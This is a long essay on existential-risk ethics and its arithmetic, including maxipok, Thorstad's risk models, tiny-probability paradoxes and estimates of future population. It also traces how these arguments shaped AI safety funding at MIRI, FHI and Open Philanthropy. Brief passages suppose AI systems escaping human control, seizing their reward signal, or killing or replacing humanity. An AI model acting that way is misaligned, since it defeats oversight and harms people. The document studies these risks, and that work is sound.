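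Their most serious objection is that suffering seems to have no matching limit. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Roughly 10²² star systems are within reach, and filling them all with suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as the happy world is good. Even a tiny chance of that future would make humanity's survival bad on average. Limiting how good the future can be, but not how bad, could therefore support extinction, the opposite of what maxipok recommends.

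The last defence is that the best use of resources may be far better than almost any other likely use. MacAskill and Assadi call what this best use would produce "valorium". If valorium is over a thousand times better than the alternatives, a future that produces little of it is worth almost nothing compared with one that produces only valorium. Reports of extreme experiences provide some evidence for this defence. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and in one survey more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

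Other evidence suggests that the best possible experience is not vastly better than the best human ones. The perceived strength of light, sound or weight rises much more slowly than the physical stimulus. Most people would also probably choose a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of their lives over a 1 in 1,000 chance of ten years of the best possible experience, with ten years of no net happiness otherwise. They should gamble if the best possible experience is more than a thousand times better than their own best moments. But minds very different from ours might be capable of much better experiences, and MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided.

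### Dividing up space

They have another answer that works even if the best uses of resources are far better than the rest. Different groups might settle different parts of space. If those who pursue the best use hold 30 percent of it, the future will be worth roughly 30 percent of what it could be. A slightly larger share would make the future slightly better, so futures would not fall into two kinds.

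One reader replied that with a vast number of groups, the differences would average out. Most futures would then have a similar total value that nobody could easily change, and avoiding extinction before the groups separated would again be the main priority. This seems right if the groups develop their values independently. It is less convincing if they all come from one civilization, because influencing its culture before they separated could shift the average.

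MacAskill and Assadi also argue that someone who is unsure whether futures divide sharply should combine a two-peaked distribution with a more spread-out one, and that the result has plenty of futures in the middle. They admit that this is too quick, since the best futures might be so much better if Dichotomy is true that this possibility dominates the calculation. They reply that there is no agreed way to compare amounts of value between moral theories, and that methods which favour theories with extreme stakes would favour ever more extreme ones without end.

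### Whether anything else would last

Maxipok might still be right if only catastrophes have permanent effects. The effects of wars, dictatorships and changes in values may all fade over millions of years, as those of most past events have. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this would support a narrower rule of maximizing the chance that civilization survives in some form. That rule would give no reason to prevent AI systems from replacing humanity and carrying on a civilization of their own.

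They also think that a lock-in is reasonably likely this century, and at least as likely as extinction. A lock-in is an event after which certain values, institutions or distributions of power become effectively permanent. They point to advanced AI, which could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and to the settlement of space. Star systems may be so far apart that a group holding one can defend it against a much stronger attacker. If so, the first settlers may keep their share and their values forever.

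If technology for permanent control arrives, events whose effects would otherwise have been temporary could have permanent ones. A dictator who holds power for ten years, for example, might use the time to secure another twenty, and still be in charge when the technology arrives. This is only a possible route, and MacAskill and Assadi offer no calculation to support their judgment about how likely lock-in is. One reader doubted that even a machine with fixed goals would stay the same, since new evidence might change how it interpreted them.

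They suggest delaying permanent decisions, for example by temporarily banning claims to resources in space or writing treaties that lapse unless countries renew them. They also suggest trying to make any lock-in better by spreading power widely and encouraging moral debate before it happens. In place of maxipok, they recommend working on "grand challenges", which include existential risks and any other events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand.

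### Objections to the 2026 paper

Some readers complained that MacAskill and Assadi criticize a stricter rule than Bostrom's. Their paper defines maxipok as the claim that in the most important decisions, any action close to the best overall must be almost as close to the best at preventing catastrophe. For example, an action that achieves 90 percent of the greatest possible total impact must achieve at least 88 percent of the greatest possible existential impact. Bostrom's version is only a rule of thumb, which can be useful even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. It should be judged by whether people who follow it do better than people who follow some other simple rule, such as pursuing grand challenges. The world government example shows that maxipok can fail, but it doesn't show how often that would happen.

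This objection counts against the stronger conclusions people might draw from the paper. But Bostrom also wrote that reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration for anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, and the paper is a fair reply to the many people who gave maxipok as their main reason for working only on existential risk.

Another objection is that Dichotomy does not have to hold for every future to guide most choices. It may be enough that most lock-ins that move humanity away from the best futures would leave it with less than 10 percent of the value it could have had. Those lock-ins would be existential catastrophes, so people following maxipok would already try to prevent them. If this is right, most of the work that MacAskill and Assadi recommend, such as preventing a permanent dictatorship, would count as existential risk reduction. The two sides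 would then disagree only about milder cases like the 5 percent loss, and there is no record of past lock-ins from which to estimate how common those would be.

Maxipok may also be easier for rivals to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do anything that could end the world, but agreeing on which values or institutions to make permanent would be much harder. This is a stronger objection to trying to improve a lock-in than to trying to delay one, since countries can agree to postpone a decision without agreeing on what it should be.

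## Objections to the arithmetic since 2013

Beckstead and MacAskill wanted to widen Bostrom's aim. Other critics accept the aim, and often the total view, but think its defenders have miscalculated. They object that the usual sums leave out later dangers, depend on tiny probabilities, or work only if people can predict the effects of their actions over millions of years.

### How continuing risk changes the sum

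Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth are the number who would live if nothing cut the future short. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad asks how much of that number is left if extinction stays possible in every later century. He starts from a model that he takes from Ord. Each century is worth *v* if humanity survives it, and each carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

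*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

The whole future is worth four centuries if the risk is 20 percent a century, and 999 centuries if it is 0.1 percent.

Now suppose that someone removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r* for what follows, which comes to *v* ÷ *r*. The gain is therefore

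*f* × *r* × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v*

If every century has the same value and the same existential risk, the value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. A higher risk leaves more to remove, but it also shortens the future being protected. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether it falls from 20 percent to 10 or from 2 percent to 1, and removing it entirely is worth only one century.

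Reducing existential risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high, as Ng had already found. Bostrom calculated that a reduction of a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives. With his population of a billion and a constant 20 percent risk, the same reduction would save 50.

A century of human life is still worth a great deal. If it contains ten billion lives, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a billion lives. Thorstad disputes the claim that even tiny reductions in risk are worth more than anything else people could do. On the same assumption, removing a trillionth of the risk would be worth a hundredth of a life.

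He tries several changes that might restore the larger figures. One is to let each century be worth more than the last. If humanity spreads through space in all directions, value might grow with the cube of time. Removing a tenth of this century's risk would then be worth 60 times as much as the present century if the risk is 20 percent, and 75 million times as much if it is 0.2 percent, so growth helps far more when the risk is already low. Another change is to suppose that people today could cut the risk in every future century at once. If the risk is 20 percent, cutting it by a tenth in all of them is worth only five-ninths of a century.

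### Whether the danger will pass

The remaining reply is that humanity is in what Sagan called the "time of perils", a period of high risk that will end if humanity survives it. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 percent chance of dying every day. One faces it for a weekend and can then expect a long life, so she should do almost anything to improve her odds. The other faces it for a year. She will almost certainly die whatever she does, and should probably focus on enjoying the time she has.

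Suppose that the risk stays at *r* for *N* centuries, counting this one, and then falls permanently to *q*. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth

*f* × *v* × [1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *v*(1 − *q*) ÷ *q*

The first term is always less than one century. The second term is the extra chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe era. The table gives the value, in centuries, of cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth. The last row extends Thorstad's figures with the same formula.

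| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 percent | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 percent | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |
| 1 in a million | 16,000 | 2,700 | 0.5 |

(The text of the paper gives 160 for a later risk of 0.1 percent, but its table and formula give 16.)

An estimate would come within a factor of two of Bostrom's 100 million lives only if the danger ended after two centuries and the later risk were about one in ten million per century, which is two million times lower than 20 percent.

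People who think extinction is likely usually do so because new technology keeps adding to humanity's power to destroy, which suggests that the risk will rise. Thorstad doubts the reasons for expecting it to fall that far. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds little in their work about how wisdom would reduce the risk, or by how much. He also argues that uniting under a world government would not reduce the risk enough. A country with 5 percent of the world's people that joined one would be protecting at most twenty times as many people as before, so its reason to prevent extinction would be at most twenty times as strong.

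Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that economic growth could end the danger. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but notes that consumption causes the danger in Aschenbrenner's model, while most people who fear engineered diseases or AI blame technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety, whereas Bostrom's explanation of why existential risk is neglected implies that they will spend much less.

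Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and volcanoes. However, Ord puts all natural risks at 1 in 10,000 this century, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk from all causes. A hostile superintelligence or an engineered disease could probably reach Mars. Settlements around other stars might be far enough away to be safe, but they would take many millennia to build.

Thorstad leaves aside one route, in which advanced AI puts the whole world under a single authority that can control every danger. MacAskill and Assadi's claim that a lock-in is reasonably likely this century makes this route more plausible. Such an authority could also impose the permanent tyranny that Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe.

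Defenders of giving priority to existential risk reduction do not have to be confident that the danger will pass. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that it ends after two centuries and that the risk is then one in a million per century. That possibility alone makes removing a tenth of this century's risk worth 160 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the danger never ends. The arithmetic in this reply is correct, but nearly all the value comes from an outcome that the defender considers very unlikely.

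Only centuries of experience could show directly whether the total risk falls, but evidence about individual dangers is available sooner. The asteroid surveys show that people can remove most of one danger, but by 2026 nobody had done the same for engineered diseases or AI.

### Recalculating a published estimate

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad applied this reasoning to other people's published estimates. The journal *Ethics* published a revised version, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, in 2024. One of his examples is Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion plan for better health systems, which they assumed would remove 1 percent of the risk from engineered diseases.

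He made two corrections to their calculation, which left out every other danger that might end humanity and assumed that the plan would reduce biological risk in all future centuries. The second correction is clearly fair, because the money pays for only one century of better health systems. The last column of the table adds a time of perils, using the formula above.

| Basis for the biological risk | Original cost per year of life | With a 20 percent total risk in every century | With 20 percent for two centuries, then 0.1 percent |
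|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | $0.13 to $5 | $250 to $1,000 | $1.60 to $6.20 |
| Laboratory research | $31 to $1,600 | $60,000 to $3.1 million | $390 to $20,000 |
| Past terrorism and war | $18 to $50 | $35,000 to $100,000 | $220 to $620 |

Thorstad estimates that the best health charities save a year of life for about $100. If the risk stays at 20 percent, none of the estimates beats that figure. If the risk falls to 0.1 percent after two centuries, only the estimates from the conference survey beat it.

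### How many people there will be

His other correction concerns population. Estimates like Bostrom's multiply the number of people a place could support by the time it stays habitable, but for decades people in most rich countries have had too few children to replace themselves. Worldwide, the average woman had more than five children in 1965 and has about 2.3 now. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that if this figure settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. At 1.8, the total is still only about 30 billion.

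Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save about 25,000 future lives in expectation, instead of the ten million in this report's opening example. Policies that persuaded people to have more children might do as much good as preventing extinction, at least on the total view.

The projection assumes that birth rates stay low for many centuries. Some groups have more children and might eventually make up most of the population, although Thorstad replies that their birth rates are falling too, and that children often do not copy their parents' family size. Computer minds, if they are possible, could multiply without these limits. Even a 1 percent chance that humanity has ten trillion descendants adds 100 billion to the expected number, several times the whole projection. Better forecasts of birth rates over the next century would therefore narrow the disagreement but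 not end it, because so much of the expected total comes from futures that demographers consider unlikely.

### Pascal's mugging

Replies like this one, and the earlier one about a 1 percent chance of safety, work because a very large payoff can make up for a low probability. Pascal's mugging is a story about where this reasoning leads. In the version Bostrom published in 2009, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic powers to reward him. Pascal doesn't believe him, but suppose he thinks there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the promise is true. If the mugger offers a quintillion days of happy life, the expected gain is a thousand days, and someone who maximizes expected value should hand over the wallet.

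Bostrom's case for reducing existential risk takes the same form when he multiplies 10⁵² lives by a minute cut in risk. In a note to the 2013 paper, he mentioned unresolved issues about extremely small chances and infinite values but did not try to resolve them. Beckstead took up the problem of small chances in the chapters on long shots in his dissertation of the same year, and he later worked on it with the philosopher Teruji Thomas.

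### The devil's tickets

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent, and she accepts. He then offers a hundred years, again lowering the probability by a thousandth of its value, and she accepts. After 50,000 exchanges she holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night.

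Every exchange looked like an improvement, yet the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking such gambles must have one of three unwelcome features:

- *Recklessness.* For any certain benefit, there is a large enough prize that a tiny chance of winning it is better.
- *Timidity.* At some point, no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight fall in the chance of winning it.
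- *Non-transitivity.* One gamble can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

Maximizing expected value is reckless if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, as on the total view. A reckless person takes the last ticket, and should also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any certain finite benefit. Speculation about infinite rewards could therefore override everything else she cares about.

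Timidity avoids this but also has strange results. Suppose a machine will save 1,000 people if a raffle ticket wins, and the ticket has a 10 percent chance. An engineer changes the machine so that it saves 10,000, except that in one of every hundred winning cases it malfunctions and saves 999. This is surely better. She repeats the improvement, each time multiplying the number saved by ten and saving one fewer person when it malfunctions. After a thousand improvements, the machine has a 9.9 percent chance of saving an immense number of people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory can imply that this machine is not better than the original, although every step improved it.

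The most obvious way to be timid is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but the answer then depends on how we describe the outcomes. For example, ten more years of happy life might have a probability of one half, but if we count each slightly different way those years could go as a separate outcome, there are a huge number of outcomes and each falls below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version that ignores only the very best and very worst outcomes, but it is still timid.

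A person who gives up transitivity can accept every exchange and still prefer the first ticket to the last. The devil could then charge her to swap the last ticket for the first and offer the same exchanges again. Beckstead and Thomas do not discuss giving up transitivity in depth.

### How small the probabilities are

Philosophers disagree about which of these features is the least bad, and no experiment can settle the question. Beckstead and Thomas also object that timid theories make the value of an action depend on what happens in distant galaxies. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, found that the general principle behind this objection conflicts with recklessness as well as with timidity, although a restricted version supports recklessness. He considers all the consistent views strange.

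The dispute matters for existential risk reduction only if the probabilities are tiny, which depends partly on who is deciding. Suppose a $1 billion programme would lower the chance of extinction by one in 10,000. A government deciding whether to fund the whole programme faces a probability similar to those people insure against. A donor who gives $1,000 lowers the risk by only one in ten billion. If every donor ignored probabilities that small, none would contribute to a programme that they should fund together.

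According to a *Summary* of her working paper, the philosopher Petra Kosonen reaches a related conclusion, that longtermism can survive even if people ignore very small probabilities. Longtermism is the later name for the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or matter most, in deciding what to do. Recent high estimates of AI risk do not answer the objection on their own, since there could be a 10 percent chance of catastrophe but only a one-in-a-trillion chance that a particular project prevents it. MacAskill and Assadi faced the same problem in 2026 and declined to let possibilities with extreme stakes decide everything.

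### When later events undo the effect

Even a large effect on the present may be gone in a million years. Long-run effects may also be hard to predict, since the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' political and economic predictions approached chance within about five years. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney built a model of how much this weakens the case for longtermism.

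He compares two ways of spending $1 million. Health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. The alternative is to reduce the risk that humanity dies out in the next thousand years. Later events can undo the benefit of survival in two ways. Humanity might die out afterwards anyway, or another intelligent species might have taken its place if it had died out. If events of either kind happen at a yearly rate *r*, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is e^(−*r* × *t*). The value of the spending is

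*p* × ∫ (*E* + *S* × *n*(*t*)) × e^(−*r* × *t*) d*t*

Here *p* is the increase in the chance of surviving the thousand years, *E* is the yearly value of life on Earth, *S* is the yearly value of each settled star, and *n*(*t*) is the number of stars settled by time *t*. Tarsney chose cautious figures for most of these. He assumed that humanity could lower the risk by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, so *p* is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He valued life on Earth at six billion healthy years annually and each settled star at 300 million. He also assumed that settlers leave after a thousand years and travel at a tenth of the speed of light.

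The table shows the value of reducing the risk as a multiple of the value of the health programmes.

| Yearly rate of events that undo the effect | If humanity settles space | If it stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.01 |

If humanity settles space, reducing the risk is better when the rate is below about 1 in 7,400 a year. If humanity stays on Earth, the rate must be below about 1 in 83 million a year. Stern's 0.1 percent annual chance of extinction is too high in both cases. The rate would also be too high if humanity were like Bostrom's rocket in midair and never reached a safer state.

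Both thresholds depend on *p*, which could easily be thousands of times too low. If $1 million lowered the risk by one in ten billion, and life on Earth became a hundred times more valuable, the Earth-only threshold would rise to 0.6 percent a year. Thorstad thinks settlers would take about a thousand years to fill a planet before moving on, which would slow the expansion to a two-hundredth of the speed of light and make the space threshold almost ten times stricter.

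Tarsney then allows for uncertainty by giving a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles space and, if it does, a further one-in-a-thousand chance that the rate is one in a million per year or less. These possibilities alone make reducing the risk worth about 47 times as much as the health programmes. He concludes that the case holds for people who maximize expected value, but that it may depend on a combination of assumptions with a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. With more optimistic estimates of *p* and of the future, that probability could be above 10⁻⁸.

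His result also bears on Beckstead's proposal to work on other lasting changes. A later government can repeal a law, and a reform that fails today may succeed a century later, so the rate at which events undo such changes is probably higher than for extinction. However, the model assumes that the spending lowers the risk, which is itself uncertain. Work meant to make people safer can also create danger, as Ord fears research on deflecting asteroids might.

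### How much people need to predict

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that, in the most important decisions people face today, the options that are near-best overall are also near-best for the far future. They answer the problem of prediction by saying that nobody has to foresee the course of history, because some states last a very long time once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest example. People need only know that one such state is better than another and be able to make it slightly more likely.

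Greaves and MacAskill compare spending on the far future with buying bednets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000. At that price, $1 billion saves 250,000 people. The table shows how much the same money would have to lower the chance of extinction to save as many lives in expectation. The first two rows use their population figures, and the others use the assumptions discussed above. The third and fourth rows assume ten billion lives a century.

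| Future | Lives at stake | Cut in risk that matches bednets |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity fills the Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 1 in 4 × 10³⁰ |
| Humanity stays on Earth for a million years | 10¹⁴ | 1 in 400 million |
| 20 percent risk for two centuries, then 0.1 percent | 8 trillion | 1 in 32 million |
| 20 percent risk in every century | 50 billion | 1 in 200,000 |
| Low birth rates continue | 25 billion | 1 in 100,000 |

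Millett and Snyder-Beattie's most favourable estimate implies that spending $250 billion would lower the risk by 1 in 5,000, or about 1 in 1.25 million for each $1 billion. That is enough in only the first three rows. Their least favourable estimate implies a reduction of 1 in 16 billion for each $1 billion, which is enough in only the first row.

Greaves and MacAskill are therefore right that the required effect can be very small, but only if the future is long. They acknowledge that their argument may also depend on a controversial assumption about very small probabilities. Measurements of how much particular projects reduce particular risks would settle more of this dispute than further estimates of how many people the universe could hold. In 2026, such measurements existed for asteroids but not for AI.

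## What the arguments changed in AI safety

Donors and researchers made AI safety a priority without waiting for measurements of its effects. Many of them published their reasons, so readers can check how much their reasoning relied on the value of the far future. Citing Bostrom or Beckstead shows that an author knew their argument and was willing to use it in public, but not that the author would have chosen differently without the argument. Only a few people have said what they would have done otherwise.

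### MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute

The oldest organization in AI safety predates most of these arguments. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000, two years before Bostrom's paper on existential risks and three before his paper on astronomical waste. Bostrom's papers therefore can't be the reason it was founded, though they may have influenced how it later justified its work and whom it attracted.

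The early case for worrying about AI hardly needed the arguments for giving priority to existential risk reduction. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues argue that a superintelligent AI could wipe people out without any malice, because it would have other uses for the energy and materials that keep them alive. They cite Matheny's 2007 paper for ways to analyse the costs and benefits of preventing extinction and Bostrom's 2002 paper for a list of its possible causes, but they don't cite his *Astronomical Waste*. They bring in the far future only near the end, where they write that the values of future civilizations are at stake.

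By 2013 the case for AI safety work put the far future first. In a comment that Beckstead quoted that year, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that many people alive today value present and future people highly. He thought that if an existential catastrophe is plausible this century, these people would conclude on reflection that reducing the risk is the most valuable thing they can do. This is a prediction about what people would think, much like Bostrom's democratic argument, and nobody has tested it with the amount of reflection Muehlhauser had in mind.

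Beckstead's thesis, that the general path of humanity's development matters most, seemed to favour broad efforts such as better education. In MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), Muehlhauser applied the same thesis to a single technology by adding a factual claim. He thought machine superintelligence was probably inevitable, and that its values would override every other trend once it existed. Almost all of our influence on the far future would then come through our influence on how superintelligence develops. He compared this to launching a probe towards solar systems that will soon be out of reach forever. Nothing people do on Earth will affect those solar systems unless it changes what is in the probe.

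Beckstead suggested a more formal version of the argument, without necessarily endorsing it:

1. The future of humanity is, roughly, all that matters.
2. That future depends far more on how machine intelligence develops than on anything else.
3. There is therefore a very strong presumption in favour of any project that makes machine intelligence develop better.
4. Research on "Friendly AI", meaning AI with reliably good goals, is the most promising way to do so.
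5. There is therefore a very strong presumption in favour of that research.

The arguments from Parfit to Beckstead support only the claim that the future is roughly all that matters. Someone who accepts that claim but expects people and institutions to keep shaping events alongside AI could still work on schools or politics. Muehlhauser was least sure that Friendly AI research was the best route, since improving forecasting or studying strategy might do more. He found it implausible that donations against malaria might do more for the development of superintelligence through their ripple effects, but he admitted that people understand such effects poorly.

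In MIRI's interview *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, Muehlhauser said that he used to hold a person-affecting view and did not count future people. He usually argues against that view by appealing to the "block universe", an idea in physics on which no moment is specially the present, so future people exist just as present people do. Beckstead answered that this refutes only views that give a special status to people who exist now, and that even defenders of those views could say they mean "now" in the rough, everyday sense. The argument does not refute views that discount people whose existence depends on our choices.

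MIRI (2014) wrote a short profile of itself for a book on effective altruism. The first reason it gave for its work was that future people vastly outnumber present ones. It then described smarter-than-human AI as humanity's greatest point of leverage on the future, and added that perhaps fewer than five people worldwide worked full time on making such AI friendly.

Yudkowsky put less weight on the number of future people. Replying to Beckstead in 2013, he said that his case did not rest only on astronomical waste. He saw the future as closer to a pass-fail test of whether people build a stable AI with good goals before something permanently prevents it. Beckstead agreed that the value of AI safety research depended more on practical details, such as how hard the problem is and how well others would handle it. But he had met a number of people whose interest in the research depended heavily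 on Bostrom's argument. His impression from these informal conversations is the best evidence that the argument recruited people.

The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded in Oxford in 2005, studied the value of the future. Its website carried the abstract of a talk by Beckstead, *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, on how important it is to lower the chance of extinction. Beckstead thought the answer depended heavily on whether it matters that people exist in the future, and on whether each further period of flourishing adds less value than the last.

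Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the institute's work on AI to a wide audience. Its last sentence describes reducing existential risk and making good use of humanity's "cosmic endowment" as "our principal moral priority (at least from an impersonal and secular perspective)". Bostrom had qualified maxipok in the same way a year earlier, and he set the impersonal perspective aside in his 2026 paper on timing. Readers can reject this claim about priority and still accept the book's main warning, that people might lose control of a machine much more intelligent than they are.

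### Why Open Philanthropy chose AI

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving, brought much larger sums into the field. Its early survey of groups working broadly on global catastrophic risks named only seven, including MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. Donors interested in the subject were therefore likely to encounter these groups' arguments.

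In 2014 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy defined global catastrophic risks as those bad enough to change "the very long-term trajectory of humanity" for the worse. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky accepted in *The Moral Value of the Far Future* (2014) that most of the good he could do may come through effects on future generations. He wrote that without this view he would probably favour aid to poor people in developing countries, and would be far more interested in animal welfare.

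Karnofsky's account is unusually direct evidence, because he names the choice he would otherwise have made. It concerns the value of future generations in general, and he gave only limited weight to Bostrom's claim that their possible numbers outweigh everything else. He saw no obvious flaw in the reasoning, but he considered it irrational to let the claim dominate his decisions, because it depends on specific predictions about a distant future that he thought were based on little except speculation.

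Concern for the far future did not make AI the top priority among the risks. In 2015, Open Philanthropy ranked biosecurity first and placed AI in the next group, with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. Its staff had paused their investigation of AI until after a conference organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, and they called the result "a major update". After the conference, a wide range of experts signed an open letter supporting research on AI's risks, and Elon Musk committed $10 million to fund that research.

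GiveWell's staff had known the arguments for years and, according to Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, had been talking to MIRI since 2011. When they began their investigation, they mainly wanted to know why mainstream computer scientists had shown so little interest. They recommended *Superintelligence* as the most detailed account of one particular risk, without endorsing all of its arguments. The open letter therefore gave them a sign that people who build AI took the danger seriously, something no estimate of future lives could have given them.

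In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016), Karnofsky announced a plan to make AI a major priority that year. He defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He then gave his reasons in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where he judged causes by their importance, how neglected they were, and whether work on them could make progress. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more, and argued that the stakes were high enough to make up for the low probability.

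He described the risk of a global catastrophe through accident or misuse, including damage that might be permanent. Unlike Bostrom in 2013, he did not base his case on the number of future lives. He had long thought the problem important and neglected, and his main doubt had been whether anyone could usefully work on it so early. He changed his mind because he now thought transformative AI might come within 20 years, and because researchers had described problems they could start on at once, such as how to stop a learning system from taking control of its reward signal.

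By October 2016 Open Philanthropy had given about $7.5 million for work on AI risk, according to a press report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Of this, $5.5 million went to start a center at Berkeley led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. That grant was more than five times the 2015 budget of either MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute, which were about $1 million each.

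### The people who carried the arguments

A few people moved between these organizations. Beckstead finished his dissertation in 2013, joined the Future of Humanity Institute, and by August 2015 was explaining Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risks to its readers. Muehlhauser left MIRI for Open Philanthropy in June 2015. According to MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015), he moved to investigate nutrition science and other possible areas for donations, so the move is evidence of a shared network but not of a plan to fund AI safety.

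In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization that has ranked risks from advanced AI first among the world's problems, MacAskill recalled attending Bostrom's seminars for *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013. He had found them frustrating and thought they would have little effect. He now considers the book enormously influential and believes most people who use its ideas don't know where they came from. If he is right, citation searches will understate Bostrom's influence, which will also be hard to tell apart from that of people who reached similar ideas on their own.

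Matheny's career is harder to interpret. After estimating the cost of preventing extinction, he went to work at IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, and became its director in 2015. In 2019 he founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University with funding from Open Philanthropy, and in 2022 he became president of RAND, a large policy research institute. His estimate evidently did not keep him from leading American security research organizations. But his appointments are not evidence that government officials adopted his count of future lives, because all three organizations advise or fund research for governments, and officials can support work on dangerous technology solely to protect living citizens.

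### A case that counts only people alive today

Some researchers came to think that appealing to the far future was unnecessary, or even unhelpful. Baum (2015), in *The far future argument for confronting catastrophic threats to humanity*, points out that people can do a great deal to prevent major catastrophes without considering benefits to people thousands or millions of years from now. Shulman, who had helped write the Singularity Institute's 2010 paper, later developed a version of this argument with the philosopher Elliott Thornley.

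Shulman and Thornley object in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that, under the argument from the far future, governments should impose extreme sacrifices on living people for tiny reductions in risk, because the loss of future generations outweighs everything else. Voters would not accept this, so a democratic government can't use the argument to set policy. Standard cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem because it counts only what living people would gain.

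They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. For AI and engineered pandemics they use Ord's estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, and for nuclear war his estimate of the chance of a full-scale war. The table compares these figures with his estimates of existential risk alone.

| Danger | Chance of existential catastrophe in a century | Chance of global catastrophe in a century |
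|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| Engineered pandemics | 3 percent | 3 percent |
| Nuclear war | 0.1 percent | 5 percent |

If the three dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 percent, which leaves a 17 percent chance of a global catastrophe. Spread evenly, that is about 1.85 percent per decade. Each American's chance of dying in one is at least five-ninths of that, because five billion of at most nine billion people would die:

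5/9 × 1.85% ≈ 1.03%

Shulman and Thornley put the risk at about 1 percent per decade, after allowing for people who die of something else first. That is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

A 1% risk over a decade of a catastrophe that would kill all 340 million Americans amounts to 3.4 million expected deaths. American agencies pay $9 million to save a life, so a programme that removed a tenth of that risk would be worth about $3 trillion to Americans. Shulman and Thornley conclude that governments should spend far more than they do on reducing such risks, even if future generations don't matter.

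AI ranks first whether dangers are measured by existential risk or by global catastrophes, but the order of the others changes. By Ord's estimates, engineered pandemics are 30 times as great an existential risk as nuclear war. Measured by global catastrophes, nuclear war ranks above engineered pandemics, although the pandemic figure is too low because it leaves out pandemics that kill billions without ending humanity's prospects. Even with AI left out of the estimate, the risk to each American would be about 0.4 percent per decade. If the estimate for AI is wrong, the general case for spending would therefore still hold, but the case for putting AI first would not.

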